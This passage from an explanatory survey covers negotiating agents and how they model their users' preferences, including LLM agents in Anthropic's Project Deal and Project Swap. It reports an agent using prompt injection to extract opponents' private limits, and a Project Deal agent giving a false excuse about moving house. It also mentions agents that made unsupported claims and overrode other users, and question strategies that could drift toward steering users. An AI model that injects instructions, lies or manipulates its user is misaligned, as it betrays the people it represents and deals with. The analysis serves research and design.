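An agent that consults its user about every offer would expose her to this effect more than one that shows her only the final contract. Baarslag and Gerding's agent asks its user about offers in order to avoid mistakes, so designers may have to weigh a more accurate user model against the risk that the questions change her preferences.

### Who made the offer

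Curhan, Neale and Ross (2004), in *Dynamic Valuation*, studied people who negotiated a student loan face to face, one as the student and the other as a financial aid officer. Participants came to like a proposal more after they had made or accepted it. The researchers also expected them to value a proposal less when the other side made it, a tendency called reactive devaluation (Ross, 1995, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*). Only the financial aid officers did this.

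The experimenters also asked some participants to rate the proposals in advance, and had some hold a short discussion before the first offers. Both steps affected how participants' liking for the proposals changed and how often the pairs agreed. Asking a user for her preferences before a negotiation could therefore affect the outcome even if the agent ignored her answers.

Users sometimes have good reason to value a proposal less because their opponent made it. If a landlord suddenly offers a six-month lease, he may know that building work will start in the autumn. An agent could ask the tenant to compare two contracts without saying which one the landlord proposed, then tell her and see whether her answer changes. If it does, she may be able to name a risk that the agent can investigate. If she can't, the agent has some reason to rely on her earlier answer.

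### A ranking that goes out of date

In this example, the agent has estimated the tenant's original utilities perfectly. The landlord offers her a six-month lease at 900 from March. The concrete offer makes her picture moving again in September, and she realises that the length of the lease matters more to her than she had thought. Her weight on lease length rises from 0.35 to 0.55, while her weights on rent and start date fall to 0.30 and 0.15. Her scores within each issue and her reservation value of 0.5 stay the same.

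| Contract | Position in her ranking | Original utility | New utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900, 12 months, April | 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 900, 24 months, March | 2 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 1000, 12 months, April | 3 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1100, 12 months, March | 4 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 1000, 24 months, April | 5 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 900, 6 months, March | not ranked | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Suppose the landlord will sign either the six-month or the 12-month contract at 1000. The agent chooses the six-month contract because it scores 0.65 and the 12-month contract scores 0.62. Under the tenant's new preferences, the six-month contract is worth 0.28 less than the 12-month one and is worse than no deal. The landlord's behaviour would not alert the agent, since he is happy to sign.

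### Updating the user model

The agent could delete all its old information, but the change reversed only two of the ten comparisons in the tenant's ranking, so deletion would also discard eight correct ones. A linear program can instead penalize the slack of each comparison, with smaller penalties for older comparisons. If the tenant now says that she prefers her third contract to her second, a program that also includes a margin in each comparison follows the new answer and can keep the rest of the ranking.

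An answer that contradicts an earlier one may be a slip. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong and there is a 5% chance that the tenant's preference between two contracts reversed after the first question. A contradiction is then about four times as likely to come from a slip as from a reversal. The agent should ask again before it discards much evidence, ideally with a different comparison that tests the same weights.

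The agent would benefit especially from asking the tenant to compare the six-month contract with its exact opposite, 1100 for 12 months from April. Their utilities again add up to 1. She used to prefer the six-month contract (0.65 against 0.35) and now prefers the opposite (0.55 against 0.45). If she answers correctly, the agent learns that her weights have changed and that the six-month contract is worth no more than her reservation value.

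Asking people about their preferences repeatedly is of limited use, because they may remember their earlier answers. *Endogenous Preferences in Negotiations*, an outline of a laboratory study, states that researchers can't reliably elicit preferences several times from the same person. Ariely and colleagues argue that people make later choices consistent with earlier ones, so an unchanged answer is only weak evidence of a stable preference.

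The agent can also let its uncertainty grow between answers. Suppose it starts by knowing that the six-month contract is better than the 12-month one by 0.03. It then assumes that this difference drifts at random, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.02 after one round and 0.10 after 25. The mean stays at 0.03, so the agent would still choose the six-month contract without asking. But the expected gain from learning which contract she now prefers rises from about 0.0006 after one round to 0.027 after 25. At the higher penalty in the 2020 competition, 0.01 per question, the agent should ask after 25 rounds but not after one. The programmer has to guess the rate of drift, and none of the experiments above measured it.

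If a change in one direction is more likely, that also affects which contract the agent chooses. A 10% chance that the tenant had switched to the new weights, with no change otherwise, would be enough for the agent to choose the 12-month contract without asking.

Support systems leave much of this work to the user. In Negoisst, users can change their scores at any time, and the system updates the value of an offer as they write their message, but they still have to notice that their preferences have changed. Reiser and Schoop's 2010 talk on the problem, *The use of dynamic preference elicitation for negotiations*, dealt with incomplete or missing information. In *Assessment of Multi-Criteria Preference Measurement Methods for a Dynamic Environment*, Lenz and Schoop argue that a single measurement is not enough when preferences evolve, and examine six interactive methods.

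In software requirements negotiation, the parties settle what a program should do. Lenz (2019), in *Designing Dynamic Decision Support for Electronic Requirements Negotiations*, notes that requirements are likely to change and designs a process to keep their assessment current. In a later book, *Dynamic Decision Support for Electronic Requirements Negotiations*, she reports that her method for adjusting preferences was more efficient than a static alternative, both objectively and in users' opinion. Efficiency matters because people won't revise their preference scores often if doing so is tedious, but it doesn't show that the revised scores are more accurate.

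### Which preferences the agent should serve

When the tenant's preferences at the end of the talks differ from those at the start, the agent has to decide which to act on. One reason to act on her initial preferences is that she stated them before the landlord could influence her. If the agent followed every change, the landlord could include a 12-month lease in all his early offers, wait for her to become attached to it, and then charge more for it. Holding to the original instructions would remove his incentive to do this. But those instructions may have depended on an arbitrary number in a question. It would also make no sense to insist on a 12-month lease after her job had been extended to two years.

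An agent could be judged by the user's final preferences, since she will have to live with the contract, has by then seen what is on offer, and has the right to change her instructions. But Curhan and colleagues found that people came to like proposals they had accepted, so her approval at the end may be partly a result of having agreed. An agent judged only by that approval could look successful with a contract she would have disliked beforehand.

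Attachment may also fade. Gimpel recommends that a support system elicit preferences again at the end of the negotiation if users are to accept an improved contract immediately. If the change in preferences is temporary and the original ones return, the system should wait a considerable time before suggesting the improved contract.

A third possibility is for the agent to serve her reflective preferences, those she would hold after learning the relevant facts and considering them without pressure. These preferences should respond to new facts but not to a random number in a question. The agent could approximate them by giving her a day to think, asking about the same trade-off in two forms, and hiding who proposed each contract. Movius and Wilson, in *How We Feel about the Deal*, question the assumption that people know why they want what they want. They recommend asking parties to rank whole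 packages without committing to any, which could show how options interact.

However, reflection may not uncover a settled preference. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. For such a person, further thought could create another preference that depends on how the agent framed the question. The agent also risks overruling what the user says because it predicts that she would think differently on reflection. Reflective preferences are therefore better used to decide what the agent should ask and tell her than to justify ignoring her answer.

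The agent should give most weight to her initial preferences if the change seems to come from pressure or a bargaining tactic, and to her later ones if she has learned a fact or discovered a new concern. If the cause is unclear and she can't be reached, the agent may still find a contract that does well under both sets of preferences. In the example, the 12-month contract at 1000 is only 0.03 worse than the six-month contract by the original utilities, and 0.28 better by the new ones. An agent that minimises the maximum regret over the two utility functions would choose the 12-month contract, without having to decide which preferences are authoritative.

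### Questions that steer the user

Ariely and colleagues had students accept or reject a price before naming their own. An agent follows the same sequence when it asks whether a contract is worth more than some cut-off. The formula for the value of information assumes that the answer reveals a utility the user already had. If the question changes that utility, the agent may mistake a change in the user for an improvement in the deal.

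Suppose the landlord will sign a 12-month contract from March at 1100, which the tenant originally valued at 0.55. The agent asks her several questions that mention much higher rents, and she then values the contract at 0.65. An agent that scored deals by her latest answers would record a gain of 0.1, although the contract is the same. If it learned its questioning strategy from such scores, it could come to favour questions that make her easier to satisfy, without any programmer intending it. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* makes the related point that one can't assume voluntary market trades make people better off if they don't reliably know what they like.

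Influence can also benefit the person. *Student Loan Nudges* (Marx and Turner, 2018) studied community college award letters that listed either a loan amount or $0, without changing how much a student could borrow. Students whose letters listed an amount were 40% more likely to borrow. Grades and completed course credits rose by 30% per additional borrower. The listed amount may have informed students or acted as a default they didn't bother to change, so the higher borrowing doesn't show that they had wanted loans all along.

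A designer could measure steering by randomly giving similar users different first questions, then comparing their later answers about the same contracts. If users who first heard a rent of 1100 later accepted higher rents than those who first heard 900, the designer would know that the questions had affected the preferences in the user model. The agent could then open with comparisons that mention no new figures, or ask the tenant to name a rent before suggesting one.

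## Language-model agents that bargain from an interview or written instructions

The tenant could also explain what she wants in ordinary sentences and leave the bargaining to a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model can discuss the flat with her, write to the landlord, read his replies and decide whether to agree. She doesn't have to rank contracts, assign points or imagine lotteries.

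### The prompt as a user model

A language model works from a prompt, the text it receives before it starts to write. Suppose the tenant's agent has this prompt: "I need a flat from 1 March, ideally for a year. I'd like to pay about 900 and can't go above 1100. Please be friendly, because he'll be my landlord." The software adds each of the landlord's messages to the prompt, and the model writes a reply. The agent never has to calculate a utility. Its user model is the prompt and whatever the language model learned in training about what people who write such instructions usually want.

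A prompt can include preferences that the earlier methods handled badly. The tenant can write that she prefers a two-year lease to a one-year lease at a rent of 900 but the reverse at a higher rent, which no additive function can represent. She can also give a reason, such as a new job that starts in March, and the agent can use that reason when the landlord proposes something she never considered.

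The drawback is that a designer can't look up how much the agent values a contract. He could have the model choose between contracts in all 153 pairs, then use a linear program to look for utilities that fit its choices. If the choices contradicted one another, no single utility function would describe the agent. Even if they were consistent, the agent might rank the contracts differently once a persuasive landlord was writing to it.

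Prompts like this one usually contain a limit, a few wishes and some advice on style. The tenant's limit has no effect here, because none of the eighteen contracts costs more than 1100. Her wishes identify the best contract. They also imply that she prefers a lower rent to a higher one, March to April, and a 12-month lease to one of six or 24 months. These preferences determine which contract she would choose in 72 of the 153 possible pairs. She hasn't said whether she would prefer 24 months to six, how much extra rent an earlier start is worth, or how bad it would be to end without a deal. Nine of the eighteen contracts are worse for her than no deal, and the agent can't tell from the prompt which nine.

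The language model has to fill these gaps, and different models fill them differently. Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog* reports an October 2026 test of three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each model received the same list of 20 products and a bare request such as "coffee beans". In six searches, the three models never all chose the same product. For coffee, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured the dark roast with the most reviews, while Opus 5 chose a medium roast in 48 of 50 runs because it was "the safest crowd-pleaser".

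This single-author test involved shopping without bargaining, but a negotiating agent faces the same gaps. A programmer can at least read and change the assumptions built into a Gaussian process, whereas a language model's assumptions are spread across billions of parameters and may change with the next version.

### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents bargained over people's own belongings, using what those people had said in interviews. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each received a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each person's answers became the prompt for their agent.

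The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging platform. The software gave them turns in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal, and they followed no fixed negotiation protocol. Nobody could intervene, and the agents never consulted their users. In the market whose deals people carried out, the agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

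The interviews covered users' preferences more fully for sales than for purchases. Sellers gave an asking price and a minimum acceptable price. If price is the only issue, an agent that knows the seller's minimum, or reservation value, and knows that more money is better needs no further user model to bargain. A buyer's agent had to choose among hundreds of objects that the interview had never mentioned. The price results therefore mainly test bargaining, while the purchases also test how well the agents understood their users.

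Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants didn't know about this difference. The table gives the main estimates and, for each, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real effect.

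| Comparison | Estimated difference | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals per person, Opus instead of Haiku | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells, Opus as seller | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, Opus as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, Opus as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance that an item sells, aggressive seller | +5.2 percentage points | 0.43 |
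| Price, aggressive seller, allowing for prices stated in the interview | +$0.95 | 0.275 |
| Price, aggressive buyer | +$0.56 | 0.778 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7), Opus instead of Haiku | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The two price effects for Opus compare sales of the same item across markets, using all 782 deals. They are large relative to the mean price of $20.05 and the median of $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did, with the same seller and buyer both times. Anthropic also reports that Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, while Opus buyers paid them $18.63. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of $2.45, probably because the two averages cover different items.

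Anthropic assigned the models at random, which makes this part of the experiment convincing. But the deals were not random, so if Opus was better at finding keen buyers, some of its price advantage came from choosing whom to deal with. The extra deals are harder to interpret than the prices, because two more purchases benefit a user only if she wanted what the agent bought.

### What the agents bought and what they made up

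One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic found this funny, but also uncanny because the agent had inferred his taste so accurately. The agent's mistake was to misjudge what a second snowboard was worth to him. Someone who values a first snowboard at $100 might not pay $10 for another. The agent had the right estimate for the snowboard on its own, but no information about what he already owned. In the 2025 ANAC league, the value of one deal also depended on the others, but the agents had the rule for combining them.

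Another employee told her agent to buy a present for itself for less than $5. She gave no preference beyond the price limit, so the agent had to supply its own. It chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3.

The model also made up facts to fill gaps. While two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, one of them apologised for a slow reply by falsely saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. The false excuse had no consequences, but if the tenant's agent invented a reason for a March start and the landlord believed it, the tenant might have to explain the falsehood after signing.

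Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, saw related behaviour in simulations where several users' agents coordinated over something shared, such as a budget or a group food order, with no prices to negotiate. Some agents made unsupported claims about other people or overrode other users' requests. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had her own agent than when one agent served everybody.

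### Tone, prices and the person who writes the prompt

Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to be pleasant to colleagues, and others told them to bargain hard and start with very low offers. Claude read the interview transcripts and classified each person's instructions as aggressive or not. Items from sellers with aggressive instructions sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also stated asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic controlled for asking price, the difference fell to about $1, which could easily be due to chance. Buyers with aggressive instructions didn't pay less.

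Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions, but its estimates for the instructions are too imprecise to fully support this. By a rough calculation from the p-value, the effect of aggressive instructions on what a buyer paid could range from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50. A saving of $3 would be larger than the saving from using Opus. The estimated effects of the instructions and the model on the chance of selling an item are nearly the same size. People also chose their own instructions, so those who chose aggressive instructions may have differed from the others in what they owned or wanted.

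The prompts included prices as well as tone, and sellers who asked for more did tend to receive more. This may be partly because their goods were worth more, but an agent given a low asking price also had little reason to start high. In one market, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent selling the same ruby started at $40 and sold it for $35.

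Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found larger differences between users. According to Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the study kept the model fixed and varied the people who wrote the prompts. The results of the delegated negotiations reproduced and amplified the differences between those people. Anthropic describes the study as finding effects of both demographic characteristics and prompting strategies, and acknowledges a tension between the study and Anthropic's own result.

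The two findings may be compatible. In Project Deal, Claude asked everyone about the same subjects and the organisers turned the answers into prompts, which probably evened out differences in how well people write instructions. People who write the whole prompt themselves can leave out a minimum price or give away too much. Expertise may also matter. Liang and Xu describe a competition in which 286 people wrote prompts for agents that held 182,812 negotiations. Its organisers, Vaccaro and colleagues, identified the strategy in the prompt as a central influence on the results.

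A difference in results between two users isn't necessarily unfair to either. Suppose one tenant gets a flat from March at 1000, while her neighbour gets one from April at 900. The first may have cared more about the date, in which case her agent did well. Or she may have been just as happy to wait but not thought to mention it. The contracts are the same in both cases, so a researcher needs a separate record of each tenant's preferences to tell whether the tenants wanted different things or only wrote different instructions.

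### Whether people noticed a weaker agent

After the trading, participants saw their results from all four markets and answered a survey before learning which market was real. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average rating was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic infers that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

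The survey was too small to establish that. By a rough calculation, at least 20 of the 28 people would have had to choose the same model for the difference to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. A rough calculation from the p-value also suggests that Opus could have raised satisfaction by as much as 0.7 points on the seven-point scale. The fairness averages may hide differences too. If the ends of the scale stand for the buyer and the seller, an agent that got better terms than the other side both when buying and when selling would still average about 4.

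Participants also had good reason to care more about whether they wanted the items than about price. In the real market, each person made an average of 2.7 purchases and 2.7 sales, so the two price effects together came to about $14 per person. If participants compared the two sets of purchases mainly by how much they wanted the items, a bargaining advantage that is clear in the prices could disappear in a survey because neither model inferred its user's wishes accurately enough.

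### Trading books after a five-minute chat

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) directly measured how well the agents understood their users. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and traded to get everyone a book they would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared this ranking with the agent's.

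The agent put 61% of the pairs in the same order as its user. Ten books form 45 pairs, so this is about 27 pairs, while a random order would match 22 or 23. Without ties, this equals a Kendall correlation of 2 × 0.61 − 1 = 0.22. For one person, the result is barely distinguishable from guessing, since about one random order in five matches at least 28 pairs. As an average over many people, it is clearly better than chance. But if most people like the same few books, an agent could also beat 50% by ranking them by general popularity, without speaking to anyone.

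Anthropic calls the 61% match surprisingly good for so short a conversation. Its value to a user depends on how the agent uses the ranking. Suppose the user's liking for each book and the agent's estimate of it follow a joint normal distribution. A 61% match then corresponds to an ordinary correlation of sin(0.22 × π/2), or 0.34. If the agent can take any book on the table, it will choose the one with the highest estimate, and on average the user will get 34% of the improvement over a random book that a perfectly informed agent would have achieved.

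| Pairs in the right order | Kendall correlation | Share of the possible improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 61% | 0.22 | 34% |
| 70% | 0.40 | 59% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 81% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 95% |

The last column assumes that the agent gets whatever it asks for, so better bargaining cannot raise its values. This fits Anthropic's main finding that the agents traded well and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their users.

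The tenant's agent had the same problem with the rent-heavy function. Even a tougher negotiator with that user model would have signed the six-month contract at 900, although the 12-month contract at 1100 is better for the tenant.

Books are a harder test than rental contracts in one respect. An agent that knows only how the tenant orders the rents, leases and dates can tell which contract the tenant prefers in 90 of the 153 pairs. If it guesses the others, it will get about 79% of all the pairs right. Novels have no features that nearly everyone ranks in the same order, so the agent has to learn more from five minutes of conversation.

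Anthropic also re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, from the French technology publication Clubic, gives some of the figures. There were 201 participants. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to make sure everyone left with a book. The second group accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, so the agents clearly responded to the instruction. But ruthless agents scored only 0.02 more than cooperative ones, while Opus agents scored 0.12 more than Haiku agents.

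According to Clubic, these scores used the ranking Claude had drawn up, so they measure success by the agent's estimates of what its user wanted. Assuming the accuracy found in the chat experiment and a score that rises evenly with rank, a gain of 0.12 on the agent's list would be worth only about 0.04 on the user's own. The cooperative agents' users probably also lost less than the scores suggest, because when an agent gave up one book for another that it ranked lower, there was a fair chance that its user preferred the second book anyway.

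Both experiments used Anthropic's own staff. In Project Deal they were volunteers, and Anthropic notes that they may have been unusually willing to let an AI system act for them. They probably also knew better than most people what to tell a language model. They traded with colleagues for low stakes, against agents made by the same company, so neither experiment shows how an agent would represent a tenant if the landlord's agent were trying to exploit it. Anthropic also sells the models it compared, which is another reason for others to try to replicate the result.

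### When the prompt contains the whole payoff

Liang and Xu tested language models that were told exactly what their users wanted. Models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated 9,840 supply contracts with one another, each specifying a quantity and a payment. The buyer knew more about demand for the product than the seller did. The prompts gave the exact formulas for profit, the probabilities of different levels of demand and the cost of delay, so any failure was in how the models bargained.

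The benchmark was a Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium of the same game, which Feng and colleagues worked out in 2015. In such an equilibrium, each side plays its best reply to the other's strategy, given its beliefs, and uses Bayes' rule to update those beliefs from the other's offers. The prompts didn't tell the models what to offer or how to update their beliefs.

The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and obtained 95.4% of the largest possible joint profit, before any deduction for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. Under the assumed costs of delay, this lost between 21% and 34% of the possible joint profit. Liang and Xu regard those costs as a stress test rather than an estimate of the real cost of a round, since two programs can exchange several offers quickly.

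The least capable models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although they had the formula to calculate the loss. Middle-ranking models did so in 0.6% of negotiations, and the best models never did. A tenant who states her reservation value in a prompt therefore can't assume that a weak agent will respect it. Liang and Xu recommend automatically checking every contract's profit. That is simple for a company with a profit formula, but a check for the tenant would need a utility for each contract, or at least a list of the ones she would refuse, and she didn't have to give that information in her prompt.

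The formulas also didn't specify how hard to bargain, and this varied between models. When both sides used the same model, the buyer received on average 40% of the joint profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models, though the figure for individual Qwen models ranged from 53% to 91%. When the best models from different companies bargained with each other, swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the division of profit by 7 to 18 percentage points.

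Within one company's range, the better model usually got more, as in Project Deal. Against an unchanged GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2% when the weaker GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-5.2 as buyer. This pattern did not hold between companies. Qwen's best model was highly capable but kept only 27% when selling to other companies' models. A user who buys the most capable agent available therefore can't be sure of getting the larger share.

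### How patient the agent should be

Patience had the largest influence on the division in this experiment, accounting for 90% of the variation that the factors in the design could explain. Users seldom mention patience in a prompt, and the tenant's prompt didn't include it.

The standard model of alternating offers, which Rubinstein published in 1982, shows why it matters. Suppose both sides know everything about each other, and a share of the profit loses value with each round of delay. Multiply it by δ_T per round for the tenant and δ_L for the landlord. If the tenant proposes first, her equilibrium share is

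(1 − δ_L) / (1 − δ_T δ_L).

If both factors are 0.8, she gets 0.56. If hers is 0.9, she gets 0.71, because the landlord knows that she loses less by waiting.

A person can't easily change how much she loses by waiting, but she can put any figure in her agent's prompt. Liang and Xu therefore separate the user's economic patience, which reflects her real loss from delay, from the agent's strategic patience, the figure it bargains with. The tenant, whose real factor is 0.8, could tell her agent to act as though it were 0.9. If the landlord's agent treated that figure as real and agreed at once, her share would rise by 0.16 to 0.71. But if agreement came only in the third round, two rounds of delay at her real factor would reduce the value of that share to 0.46, and she would have done better using 0.8.

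The best setting in the experiment depended on the model and on whether it was the buyer or the seller. Each agent's prompt also stated both sides' discount factors, whereas a real landlord would have to guess the tenant's patience from her agent's messages. The instruction might therefore have much less effect in a real negotiation.

### Instructions that an opponent can extract

A prompt is a user model in plain language, and an agent can reveal its contents when it writes to the other side. In one of Project Deal's markets, the agent for a man called Rowan said in its first message about wanting a bicycle that he had up to $100 to spend. Every participant had the same budget, but the message also revealed that he was willing to spend all of it on a bicycle. The seller's agent asked for $75 and accepted $65, so the disclosure may have done no harm, though a more calculating seller could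 have started at $100.

An opponent can also deliberately try to extract the information. Clubic reports that one of the most effective agents in Vaccaro's competition, where the subjects included employment contracts and leases, used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages that led opposing agents to reveal private information. If the landlord's agent did this to the tenant's, it might learn that she could pay 1100 and then never offer a lower rent. The agents on the Genius platform were safe from this attack because they could send only bids, acceptances and refusals.

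A designer could keep the tenant's limits out of the prompt and store them in a separate program that checks each contract before the agent signs. The language model could not reveal limits it never received, but it would also have to bargain without them and might waste rounds on contracts that the program would reject. Liang and Xu tried a different restriction, allowing agents to exchange only numbers. This prevents persuasion and injected instructions, but with GPT-5 mini on both sides, it also raised the buyer's share from 41.9% to 51.3%.

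### Going back to the user

In Project Deal, Claude asked all its questions before the trading started. In the published part of one interview, Rowan requested a cowboy voice and Claude asked how dramatic it should be. He wanted it very dramatic, but the agent learned nothing from this about what kind of bicycle he needed or what it was worth to him. Asking the snowboarder what equipment he already had would have taken no longer and would have prevented a useless purchase.

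Some gaps in the prompt matter much more than others, and an interviewer can find the important ones by working out what the prompt leaves undecided. If the tenant adds that she would prefer two years to six months, the agent can settle another 18 of the 81 open pairs. If she explains that she can't face moving twice in a year, it can discard all six of the six-month contracts. An agent that only accepts comparisons would need several questions to learn as much. A language model's greatest advantage as an interviewer is probably that people naturally give reasons, which the model can apply to contracts nobody asked about.

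The user may still prefer a short interview. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe people who delegate to an AI agent as weighing the quality of a decision against the effort it saves them. Ten minutes of questions may be too long for a $12 purchase, but for a year's lease it would be little effort to answer an extra question, or a message during the talks when the landlord offers something unexpected.

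Anthropic says it does not think agents outside an experiment should trade without any consultation with their users. According to Clubic, which cites the *Financial Times*, the company is preparing standards of conduct for negotiating agents and has asked law firms how they represent a client. One question is when an agent should return to its user during a negotiation. Another idea was to have the user sign a document setting out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. This would make the limits clearer, but a tenant who forgot to mention the six-month lease in a chat could also leave it out of the document.

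The experiments by Dong and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues tested language models that question their users, but neither included an opponent. The book market would be a good place to test such models against other agents. One group of agents could trade after the usual chat, while a second could also ask their users to compare two or three books that other agents were willing to give up. The researchers could then score the books each user received by that user's own ranking. By the calculation in the table above, raising the match from 61% to 70% of pairs would increase the user's share of the possible improvement from about a third to nearly three-fifths. The researchers would also have to count how often the agents interrupted their users, because an agent that needs approval for every swap might save its user no effort.

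## Judging whether the agent represented its user faithfully

A tenant who dislikes the contract her agent signed may have one of three complaints. If the agent had a wrong model of what she wanted, asking her better questions would help. If it had the right model but bargained badly, a better strategy would help. If it did something she never authorised, such as telling the landlord the most she could pay, limits on what it may say and sign would help. The contract alone doesn't show which of these remedies she needs.

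### Four measures that can disagree

Researchers can judge an agent by four measures:

- Rank correlation compares the agent's order of the possible contracts with the user's true order.
- The utility of the deal is what the signed contract is worth under her true utility function. Vente and colleagues describe the average of this figure as by far the most common measure of a negotiating agent.
- Regret is how much more utility an agent would have obtained if it had known both the user's preferences and what the opponent would accept.
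- Satisfaction is how the user says she feels about the result.

Suppose four tenants with the same preferences as before each send an agent to a different landlord. The first agent in the table signs the six-month contract, and the second signs the April one. The satisfaction ratings are invented, but the other figures follow from the tenants' utilities.

| Agent | What the landlord would sign | Rank correlation | Utility | Regret | Satisfaction (1 to 7) |
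| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses the rent-heavy function | 900, 6 months, April; or 1100, 12 months, March | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 6 |
| Concedes too early | 1000, 12 months, March or April | 1 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Meets a stubborn landlord | 1100, 12 months, March | 1 | 0.55 | 0 | 3 |
| Reveals that she could pay 1100 | 1000, 12 months, March | 1 | 0.82 | 0 | 7 |

Each measure ranks the agents differently. The rent-heavy function has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the tenant's true order, yet it leads to the only contract worse for her than no deal. The agent that met a stubborn landlord got a poor contract, but no one could have got a better one. The tenant whose agent revealed her limit is delighted, and no measure in the table records the disclosure. She may notice it a year later, when the landlord asks for 1100 to renew the lease.

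Regret can be split to separate a wrong model from bad bargaining. The researcher runs the same bargaining strategy again with the user's true utility function. Write U* for the result with full knowledge, U₁ for the result of the second run and U₀ for the result the agent really obtained. Then

regret = (U* − U₁) + (U₁ − U₀).

The first difference comes from bargaining and the second from the user model. For the agent with the rent-heavy function, the whole 0.10 comes from the user model, because with the true function it would have signed the 12-month contract. For the agent that conceded too early, the whole 0.20 comes from bargaining. The second difference can be negative if a mistaken user model happens to lead to a better deal.

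In a real negotiation nobody knows what else the landlord would have signed, so regret can usually be measured only in simulations. Satisfaction is easy to measure in real people, but it depends on more than the contract. *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) cites an inventory by Curhan and others that lists four things people care about in a negotiation: the terms, how they feel about themselves (for example, whether they lost face), the process and the relationship with the other side. People also judge a deal by what they think the other party got, so a tenant could become less satisfied with the same contract after hearing that the landlord was pleased with it. Satisfaction can also fail to reflect a real loss, since participants in Project Deal didn't seem to notice when a weaker model got them worse prices.

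### Conditions for delegating a negotiation

In a 2017 paper, Baarslag, Kaisers, Gerding, Jonker and Gratch tried to explain why people rarely used autonomous negotiators, even for renewing a phone or energy contract. They concluded that an agent needs to represent its user accurately, remain reliable over the long term and earn the user's trust.

To represent a user accurately, an agent needs a good description of the negotiation as well as of the user's preferences. If its description of a lease negotiation leaves out break clauses, the agent will never ask for one. Experts can build detailed descriptions, but users may not understand them well enough to correct them. Baarslag and colleagues suggest that the agent keep two models, a detailed one for its own calculations and a simpler one for talking to the user.

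The long-term condition applies to agents that negotiate repeatedly, for instance over a household's energy. Because the user's preferences may change over time, the paper recommends assessing the user model repeatedly and asking the user again whenever the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking. A user who notices her agent pursuing outdated aims may stop using it.

To earn trust, the agent should involve the user and make the consequences of its actions clear. It would do most of the negotiating, bring possible agreements to the user for comment, and conclude deals on its own only within certain margins. For small stakes, a guaranteed range of outcomes may be enough, like the price range a taxi app shows before a ride. For larger stakes, the paper suggests a measure of risk such as conditional value at risk, the average outcome in the worst cases, such as the worst tenth.

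If the agent states these guarantees in utilities, they are only as reliable as its user model. An agent with the rent-heavy function could promise the tenant a contract worth at least 0.6 to her and then sign one that is actually worth 0.45 to her. A promise about the terms themselves, such as "at least 12 months, and at most 1000 a month", does not depend on the model, and she can check it by reading the contract.

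### What a human agent would owe

The legal duties of people who negotiate for others are a useful standard for judging a software agent. The main American summary of these rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, excerpted in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). It defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another person will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Because both parties are persons under this definition, the duties don't straightforwardly bind a computer program.

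The duty of loyalty requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. It also forbids the agent to use or share the principal's confidential information for the agent's own purposes or a third party's. The duty of obedience requires the agent to act only within its actual authority and to follow all lawful instructions.

A principal's consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as the agent also working for the other side, is valid only if the agent has acted in good faith and disclosed every material fact it knows or should know. The consent must also cover a specific act or a specified type of act, so a general instruction to do whatever seems best would not be enough.

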